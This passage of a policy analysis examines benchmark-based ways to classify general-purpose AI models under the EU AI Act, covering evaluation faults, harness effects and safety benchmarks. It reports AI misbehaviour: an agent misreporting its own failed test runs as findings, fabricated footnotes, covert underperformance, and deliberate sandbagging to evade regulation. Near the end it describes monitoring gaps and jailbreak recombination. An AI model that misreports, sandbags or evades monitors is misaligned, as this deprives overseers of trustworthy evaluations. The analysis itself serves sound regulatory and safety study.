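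Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the threshold, a choice they call arbitrary. The model just below it in their table is Mistral Large 2411, the November 2024 version of the largest model from the French company Mistral.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o result | Weighted | Mistral result | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
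| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Score | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The published scores, which use unrounded weights, are 0.993 for GPT-4o and 0.942 for Mistral Large. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the threshold, and Mistral Large misses it by 0.05.

Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a simpler version, which averages the four results equally or lets the regulator choose the weights. They think it would lose very little accuracy and be easier to explain to the public. With equal weights, GPT-4o leads Mistral by about a third of a percentage point.

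### How well the method held up

In the study's data, the first principal component explains 69 percent of the variance, the second 18 percent and the third 6 percent. If the four benchmarks had nothing in common, each component would explain about 25 percent, so a general factor clearly exists. But the score leaves out nearly a third of the variation between models, and the fit is weaker than in the work of Ruan and colleagues.

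Part of the reason may be the data, which Hobbhahn and colleagues describe as a proof of concept with many known failures. They estimated some missing results statistically, and the test of DeepSeek-R1 did not work properly. The table also lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73 percent on MATH-level-5, the same as OpenAI's o1-preview. This score cannot be right, and errors like it affect the weights for every other model.

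To test the method, Hobbhahn and colleagues altered the data in several ways and checked whether the models stayed in the same order. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order in both rankings and 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.966, which means that nine of the 528 pairs formed by the 33 models changed places. With noise of 5 points, tau fell to 0.913, or 23 pairs. For 10 points, the study reports two values, 0.7208 and 0.8182, and only the second corresponds to a whole number of pairs. Removing one benchmark at a time gave values between 0.913 and 0.932, and removing two at a time gave values between 0.799 and 0.883. The study also removed random groups of models, and the average was still 0.978 without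 20 of the 33. It concludes that the method is robust enough "for all practical intents and purposes".

### A stable ranking can still give an unstable classification

That conclusion is too strong for a regulator. Most of the 528 pairs are easy to order because one model is far better than the other. No plausible amount of noise would put Llama 2 13B ahead of o1-preview, for example, and every such pair pushes tau towards 1. But a classification depends only on which side of the threshold each model falls, so the few models close to it are the ones that matter.

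The calculations in the rest of this subsection are ours and use the published scores. GPT-4o answered 87 of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions correctly, and Mistral answered 83. Each additional correct answer adds 3.27 / 198, or about 0.017, to the overall score, so four more would have added about 0.066 and put Mistral above the threshold.

The noise test leads to the same conclusion. If each of the four results varies independently by 2.5 points, the overall score varies by

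0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) ≈ 0.13

which is more than twice the gap between the two models. Even with the threshold held fixed, Mistral would have about a 35 percent chance of ending up above it. Three other models are also within 0.26 of GPT-4o, two standard deviations of this noise.

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider 2.5 points a large disturbance, but the random choice of questions can shift a score by more. For a model that gets 42 percent on GPQA-diamond, replacing the questions with 198 others of the same kind would typically move the result by about 3.5 points. This matters if the score is supposed to measure ability in general, which is what the Act refers to, but much less if providers all use the same questions and only want to know how they did on those.

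The choice of benchmarks has an even clearer effect. Mistral scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and slightly lower on the other three tests. The table below shows how GPT-4o's lead changes when one benchmark is dropped and the other weights stay the same. It also shows the rank agreement that Hobbhahn and colleagues found for the same change.

| Benchmark dropped | Rank agreement (tau) | GPT-4o's lead over Mistral |
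|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | −0.05 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | −0.01 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.921 | 0.24 |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | −0.02 |

In three of the four cases, Mistral overtakes GPT-4o and would count as having high-impact capabilities. A new analysis would change the remaining weights a little, but Mistral also overtakes GPT-4o in the same three cases when the weights are equal. So whether Mistral faces the extra duties could depend on whether the regulator considers HumanEval saturated, even though the overall ranking hardly changes.

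The method can still separate clearly stronger models from clearly weaker ones, and any threshold, including the compute threshold, has borderline cases. But a provider can calculate compute in advance, while a model's score is an estimate. A fair rule would have to state how much uncertainty is acceptable and how to treat a model whose score is too close to the threshold to classify reliably.

### The reference model and the six-monthly update

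The choice of reference model matters far more than these statistical details. Nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference, six with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only two with o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat the choice as a question of law, policy and risk, and leave it to the enforcement authority. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference than GPT-4o.

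Under the proposal, the regulator would review the method every six months, retiring saturated benchmarks, adding new ones, raising the threshold and updating the testing instructions, especially for agents. Models that fall below the new threshold would no longer count as having high-impact capabilities, as the Act's relative definition implies.

The threshold is supposed to lie between the weakest of the "most advanced" models and the strongest of the rest. This is somewhat circular, because the regulator must decide which models are the most advanced before it can set the number that identifies them. The score is still useful for classifying later models, but it does not determine how many models the frontier includes.

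Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index of model capability for about a year after March 2023, while no later model has led for much more than three months. But a shorter cycle would be hard to fit with EU procedure. If the threshold is set in a delegated act, each change has to go through the Parliament and the Council, which can object. The Commission might instead set out the method in the act and publish the figures separately, if Article 51(3) allows that.

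Each update also changes the scale of the scores, so the regulator would have to retest the reference model and every model near the threshold. Some of these models may no longer be available.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, avoids most of this retesting. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out the original method, which Epoch AI has since developed further. It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare pupils who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

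1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On ARC-AGI, a reasoning test with a steep slope, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent, and on WeirdML, a programming test of the same difficulty, about 35.

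Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using whatever results exist. It can compare two models tested on different benchmarks as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Epoch can therefore add a new benchmark and still use the old scores. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In June 2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four informative results to be included.

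Unlike the JRC method, the index includes a margin of error. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129.05, with a 90 percent interval from 124.1 to 130.7. The Mistral model that narrowly failed the JRC test scores 128.77, with an interval from 124.4 to 130.8. On this evidence, the two are indistinguishable. Llama 3.1 405B was well below GPT-4o in the JRC table, but its index score of 128.97 is almost the same as GPT-4o's.

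The same problem exists at today's frontier. The JRC study on training compute suggested concentrating on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In the September data, the tenth-best model scores 157.1 and the twentieth 155.1, but the interval for each is more than four points wide. The frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the index is precise enough to distinguish a leading model from one a year behind, but not to justify a class of 10 models over a class of 20.

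Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates all of them when new results arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 points, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists it at 166. A company whose model crossed a legal threshold in this way could reasonably complain that the model itself had not changed. The Commission could address this by freezing the index on a fixed date for each decision.

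A single number also hides differences between fields. When GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points overall, it had 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. Epoch publishes separate indices for these two fields and for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity index is probably the most relevant of the three to systemic risk, because cyber offence is one of the dangers the Commission lists.

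Some evidence suggests that the general ranking doesn't depend much on who compiles it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index based on a different set of benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions. As with Kendall's tau, though, the correlation can be high across a wide range of models even if many closely matched models switch places.

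The origin of the data is another concern for legal use. Some results come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish, although others come from Epoch's own tests and independent sources. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and some of the company's researchers worked on it, but Epoch has full rights over the index. The code is public, so the AI Office could apply the method to results it had checked itself.

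By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests of these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Leading the index still shows that a model is ahead of its competitors, which is all Article 3(64) requires.

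### METR's time horizon

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more concrete measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

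To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for its probability of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

At a 50 percent chance of success, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is shorter.

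A legislator could write "able to complete eight-hour tasks half the time" into a law, and people outside the field would understand it. The measure also gives some indication of autonomy, which the four-benchmark formula does not. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and its researchers expect horizons to vary greatly between fields, so a long horizon in programming would be weak evidence of capability in biology.

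The figures are also less exact than they look. METR's January 2026 set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the data for 26 models and found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI within the range that takes people about two to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

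ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined the effect of errors in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an eight-hour threshold might correspond to anything from three and a half to 18 hours. If the error affected all tasks equally, the models would stay in the same order, so it would be safer to use the measure to compare a model with a reference model than to set a limit in hours. But it would then lose much of its appeal as a measure the public can understand.

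The best models are also now too capable for the task set. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models continued to improve quickly where a computer can check the answer, but did worse where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

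METR does not promise to test every important model, and an evaluation normally takes at least one to two weeks. The Commission would have to pay for a more complete service or build its own, with tasks that providers had not seen.

### Scales of ability

The JRC studies contain another possible yardstick, although it was designed to determine whether a model is general enough to count as a general-purpose model, not whether it poses systemic risk. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) draws on research into human intelligence to list 14 cognitive abilities, which it reduces to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

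One proposal is to measure each domain using Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). Evaluators rate how much of an ability each test question demands, then look at which levels of demand a model can handle, rather than only counting its correct answers. This produces a profile of the model with a level for each domain. In principle, a regulator could replace the questions without changing the scale, as long as it rated the new ones consistently.

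A regulator still has to turn the profile into a yes-or-no decision, and Burden and colleagues compare several ways to combine the domains. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in three domains and level 1 in the fourth. The ordinary average is 3.25. The geometric mean, which multiplies the levels together and takes the fourth root, is 2.83, and the harmonic mean, which gives low levels the most weight, is 2.29. If the threshold were 3, the model would exceed it only with the ordinary average. A regulator that cares about generality has good reason to prefer the geometric or harmonic mean, because a very strong domain then compensates less for a very weak one.

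Burden and colleagues do not specify the type of average or the numerical threshold, and the Commission's guidelines use a compute figure instead. To adapt the scales to systemic risk, the regulator would have to check that they can still distinguish between the best models, then set much higher levels.

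## Why a capability score can mislead a regulator

All of these methods rely on test results to show what a model can do. The results fail to show this if the test has become too easy, the model has already seen the answers, the tester ran the model badly, or the provider wanted a low score. Even an accurate score may not predict how the model performs outside the test. The direction of an error matters to a regulator as well as its size, because a wrong score can either label a model as a systemic risk by mistake or, if it is too low, leave out a model that should be included.

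### Saturation

Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can't show which is better. When Hobbhahn and colleagues ran their four example benchmarks in early 2025, the leading models were already near this limit on HumanEval, and one was near it on MATH-level-5. The table gives the three highest scores on each benchmark, in percent, leaving out the impossible mathematics result for Llama 2 7B.

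| Benchmark | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 97.0 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| MATH-level-5 | 95.2 | 88.0 | 73.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.3 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| GPQA-diamond | 71.7 | 66.2 | 61.1 |

Scores have risen since then. By December 2025, OpenAI and Google had both reported more than 90 percent on GPQA-diamond, which had been the hardest of the four. The study also recommends SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, but did not run it. The best score on that test in February 2026 was 80.9 percent, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

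The study's rule would retire a benchmark too late, because it requires the three best models to be within one percentage point of the ceiling. Each of the three could get at most one question wrong on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, or on GPQA-diamond, which has 198. Hobbhahn and colleagues think some GPQA-diamond questions may be unanswerable or have an incorrect official answer. HumanEval did not meet the rule in their trial, even though they had doubts about that benchmark.

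A regulator could lower the maximum score it expects on a benchmark to allow for faulty questions, but someone first has to find the faults. OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 tasks, out of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious defects in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 tasks. A model that solved every sound task and none of the defective ones would therefore score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was only three points lower, so models had far less room to improve than the nearly 20 points the test seemed to leave.

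Replacing old tests with harder ones helps for a while. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored under 1 percent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9 percent in one of the two ways ARC Prize had run it. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November.

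Top scores on other hard tests are also at or near the maximum. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual contest on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of ARC-AGI, rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

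These dates are a problem for a regulator that reviews its benchmarks every six months, as the JRC study proposes. A test that no model could do at the spring review might be nearly useless by autumn. The regulator would need harder tests in reserve and a better rule for retiring old ones. It could retire a benchmark that no longer separates the reference model from slightly weaker models by more than the margin of error. This rule uses scores near the threshold, where models are classified, and the regulator can apply it without knowing the benchmark's true ceiling.

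If a regulator kept a saturated test too long, the class of models with systemic risk would grow, because a much weaker model may match the leaders on a test where they all score 97 percent. The test could still be useful for the first step of the JRC screen, which only has to find models that are far behind.

### Contamination

Developers train models on much of the public web, including pages where people have posted benchmark questions and their solutions. A model can then reproduce a posted answer instead of working it out, which makes its score higher than its ability justifies, even if the developer did not intend to cheat.

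SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to memorisation because each task is a real bug from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the programmers' original fix is public. To test for memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the task's identification number.

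GPT-5.2 solved 31 defective tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the grading program accepted only solutions that used a parameter with a particular name, which the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A better programmer who had never seen that version would probably have failed the task.

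OpenAI competes with the companies whose models it tested, but it found the problem in its own model too. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases using the same method. The JRC basket includes 50 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. If they have the same share of defects as the full set, about eight are faulty, and each accounts for two percentage points of the score on those 50 tasks.

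A little memorisation can change a model's classification. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 0.739 in the JRC example, below the threshold of 0.993. With the published weights, memorising the answers to 16 more of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions would have put it above the threshold.

Keeping the questions secret, the obvious remedy, would prevent providers from testing their own models. They need to run these tests because the Act gives them only two weeks to notify the Commission of a model that qualifies. Secrecy would also make faults in the test harder to find. Because SWE-bench's tasks and graders were public, OpenAI's engineers could show that the graders rejected correct solutions. A provider whose model was classified as having systemic risk on the basis of a secret test could not check the test for such faults.

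The best compromise seems to be to use both public and hidden questions, which the JRC study allows. The provider would run the public version and notify the Commission if the score was high enough. The AI Office would then test models near the threshold on hidden questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that did much better on the public questions was probably trained on them. After each review, the AI Office could publish the hidden questions it had used so that providers could check the grading. It could then write new ones for the next round.

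The hidden questions would not stay secret for long if the AI Office sent them to a model on the provider's own servers, where the provider could record them. Running the model on hardware the Commission controls would be safer, and the Commission's power to demand access to a model's weights should make this possible. Writing new questions twice a year would cost far less than building a new kind of test.

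### Elicitation

Contamination makes a score too high, whereas poor elicitation makes it too low, sometimes by a very large amount. In the JRC trial, DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33 models, although it was one of the leading models of early 2025. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. The test counted the missing answers as wrong.

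R1 scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, while DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, scored 76.3 percent. R1 would have failed the first step of the screen, which required at least 65 percent, and the regulator would have stopped testing it.

The mistake would also have been hard to notice at that stage, because 49.9 percent is a believable result for a weaker model. The clearest sign of failure was R1's score of 7.1 percent on GPQA-diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25 percent, but under the screen nobody would have run that benchmark. Another reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, scored 2.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10 percent, so it probably had a similar problem. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe R1 as a special case and warn that they may have missed others.

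This kind of failure is easy to prevent. Providers could report how many answers were missing or cut off, and the regulator could reject any run in which the share was above 1 or 2 percent. But even a good researcher or a good model can easily make the error. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the failures as an important finding about the models.

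#### Two scores for the same model

GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed greatly between two harnesses, even though both runs worked as intended. A harness is a program that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it decides to keep. The other harness, the "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it becomes too long. ARC Prize tested the model with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort.

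| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depends heavily on effort with the standard harness, but effort makes almost no difference with the adapter because the model nearly always succeeds. OpenAI had already seen the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

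The gap is smaller for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's scores of 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with the adapted one.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's higher score to the software around the model. One legal argument for this view is that Article 51 classifies models, and a harness is not part of the model. The standard harness also treats every company's model alike and prevents providers from tuning the setup to the test.

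The argument for the higher figure is stronger. The adapter lets the model retain its earlier reasoning, but does not supply the rules of the games or any advice on how to win them. OpenAI describes the two settings as options in its ordinary programming interface, so customers can switch them on. If customers can get a result from a model, it makes little sense to classify the model as though they could not. Annex XIII also lists access to tools among the factors the Commission must consider, which suggests that the legislators did not have an isolated model in mind.

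The law should therefore use the best score that a competent customer could get with generally available settings at a reasonable cost, and it should exclude software written for one particular benchmark. It would need to define "reasonable cost", because the runs in the table cost between about $17,000 and $48,000 each, far more than the $1,000 at which Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark too expensive. Maximum effort cost the least in both columns because the model needed fewer moves.

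The reference model must be tested with the same harness as the model it is compared with. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with that harness and 100 percent with a different one. A regulator that compared Fable's 79 percent with Astra's 100 percent would mostly be comparing harnesses.

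For agent tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose giving every model the same simple setup, with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. They argue that the setup does not have to bring out a model's best performance, because the regulator only needs to compare models. This works if a simple setup lowers every model's score by about the same amount. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-6 Astra show that it may lower one model's score far more than the others'.

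### Deliberate underperformance

Companies normally want high benchmark scores, which help to sell their models. But if a model scores just above a legal threshold, the company has a reason to prefer a lower score, since a drop of a few points could spare it the cost of the extra duties. It could train the model to do worse on the tests, or run the tests badly.

The JRC screen would make it easy for a provider to avoid classification by deliberately lowering scores, because its model would only have to fail the first step rather than lower its overall score. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came seventh in the trial, well above the example threshold, but scored 68.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, the test used in the first step. Losing three and a half points on that test would have ended the assessment, however well the model did at mathematics or programming.

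Hobbhahn and colleagues reply first that a low score would damage the company's reputation. This is convincing for the leading developers, who compete on published results. Their models would be so far above any likely threshold that they could escape classification only by looking much worse than their rivals. But a company near the threshold would need to give up only a few points, and its customers may care more about price. A low score also damages a company's reputation only if customers look at that test, so a poor result on MMLU-Pro will do no harm once developers have moved on to newer ones.

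A company could publish one score and submit another to the regulator. The JRC instructions specify a plain prompt without worked examples, while Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best published MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate prompts and repeated attempts. The two scores would therefore differ even if the company were honest, which would make a dishonest difference harder to spot.

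Their second reply is to ban providers from training on the test questions to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations. Hidden questions would also help, because a model trained to fail the public questions should do unexpectedly well on hidden ones. The ban would not catch a company that weakened its model across a whole subject. Such a model would do badly on both sets of questions, and the regulator would have to find out whether the ability was gone or a little further training would restore it.

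The most useful reply is that the authority's own test result counts if it is substantially better than the provider's and was obtained with the methods the provider says it used. This works well against a provider that misreports its results, but not against one that uses poor methods and describes them honestly, because the authority would repeat those methods and get the same low score. The rule should let the AI Office use any generally available method, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case.

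The AI Office could not test every model this way, but it could test those that score slightly below the threshold and a random sample of the others. Providers would then know that the Office might discover a false score, and a small staff could do the testing.

Models can also underperform without their developer intending it or noticing, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026).

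### Validity

Even if a test is new, secret and properly run, its score is only useful if it predicts something the regulator cares about. Researchers call this validity. A driving theory test, for example, may measure knowledge of the rules accurately but predict poorly who drives safely.

The JRC's own researchers have doubts about benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 studies that identify shortcomings in benchmarking, including contaminated data, poor documentation, gaming and weak validity. The European Commission (2025) summarised the concern as being about the use of benchmarks for sensitive topics, including high-impact capabilities and systemic risks. Within about a month of that review, the JRC, the Commission's science service, also published the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues to classify models with benchmarks. The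 proposal cites the review and is compatible with it, but does not test whether its score predicts anything outside its basket of benchmarks.

Epoch AI has since begun to grade individual benchmarks. In the October 2026 round reported by Mantell and Stewart, it verified one benchmark and judged three to be flawed. It could not judge four others because too little information about them was public. Eight benchmarks are too few to represent the field, but a regulator should expect to reject many candidates.

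#### Tests and real work

The need for automatic scoring is one cause of weak validity. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) explains that tests that run quickly and repeatedly have to use clean tasks with a clear end, while real work is messier. GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, but when an Epoch researcher gave the leading agents three tasks from his own job in February 2026, they failed all three. One agent copied an article into a newsletter platform but invented the footnotes.

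The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects when the index was released. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Scores are rising fast, though part of the increase may come from better software around the newer models. Even the highest score is still far below what near-perfect scores on other tests would suggest.

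Epoch's later studies compare models' overall benchmark scores directly with their performance on work tasks. Epoch's staff gave models tasks from their own regular work, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Hong and colleagues reported that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 percent of the requirements on average. The two models also had similar scores on Epoch's capability index, so the index was consistent with the graded results in this case.

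A month later, Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two models had roughly the same score on the index. The index therefore probably doesn't measure everything that matters for this kind of work.

This result needs some caution because the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation. If the November round was about as large and the tasks counted equally, a model that fully succeeded on two tasks instead of completely failing them would score 18 points higher. The order of the models also changes with the kind of professional work tested. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its weakness in software engineering.

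The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that can finish only a sixth of freelance projects may still qualify. A model that is bad at animation may also be very good at hacking. A regulator would be mistaken to treat a high score as proof that a model has a particular ability, or a low score as proof that it doesn't.

Ability profiles like those that Burden and colleagues propose may give better predictions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* tests such profiles using 18 rating scales, 15 language models and 63 tasks. The profiles predicted success on individual new questions better than strong statistical alternatives did, especially when the questions were unlike those used to build the profiles. A regulator could ask for evidence of this kind before adopting any basket. For models near the threshold,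 it could also have experts grade a few realistic tasks by hand. That would be slow and expensive, but only a few models would need it.

### Which faults can change a classification

A fault affects a yes-or-no decision only if it moves a model to the other side of the threshold. For example, if a defective question lowers every model's score by the same number of points, including the reference model's, the threshold falls by the same amount and every model stays on the same side of it.

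Differences among the very best models mostly matter for ranking them. Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better at Epoch's work does not affect a classification that puts both in the same class. Saturation is also mainly a ranking problem while the threshold is well below the test's maximum score. It affects the classification when the reference model itself scores near the maximum, because weaker models can then get similar scores. Under the Act's relative definition, this will happen often unless the regulator keeps replacing its tests.

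Contamination can change the result for models near the threshold, like Nova Pro, but it is unlikely to make a weak model look like a leading one on several different tests at once. Failed elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the most serious faults for classification because they can make a capable model look weak. Failed elicitation put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the table, and deliberate underperformance could do the same to any model whose provider was willing to accept the damage to its reputation.

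Scores that are too low by mistake are also the least likely to come to light, because a provider has reason to contest a score that is too high, and can supply the evidence, but has no reason to report one that is too low. The AI Office should therefore concentrate its checks on low scores that look wrong. It can find them by comparing a result with the model's training compute, the scores in the company's advertising and the scores of the model's predecessor. DeepSeek-R1 scored 26 points lower on MMLU-Pro than the model it was built from, which would have been reason enough to run the test again.

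## Safety benchmarks: what they measure and whether a bad result shows systemic risk

A capability score can show how good a model is at mathematics or programming, but not whether it could help with an attack or whether it deceives its users. Safety benchmarks are meant to test for these risks. In the JRC study *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) argues that these tests should help decide which models count as systemic-risk models. Whether a test can do this depends on which of three quite different kinds of safety benchmark it is.

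### Ability, propensity and safeguards

A dangerous capability test measures whether a model can do something seriously harmful or give real help with it. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do without being asked to, such as lying about its work. A safeguards test measures how well the model and the filters around it resist people who want harmful help.

ExploitBench, a current test of dangerous ability, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. GPT-5.6 scored 78.5 percent, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score has since saturated the test. OpenAI also ran its own evaluations and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown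 flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

To measure propensity, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its staff give to its programming agent, Codex, and counted how often the model's behaviour raised a flag. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator could not derive a threshold from this comparison of two models from one company. *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the more fundamental objection that counts from everyday tasks can't support general claims about a model's alignment.

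The objection has some force on statistical grounds alone. If 54,000 tasks produced no case of some behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. At that rate, a model that handled ten million such tasks a day might misbehave about 550 times daily. These figures hold only if the simulated tasks resemble real ones and the monitor notices every case. Campus Technology also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

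*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, describes a benchmark that tests models' safeguards. FAR.AI's researchers broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and calculated what it would cost an attacker to find one.

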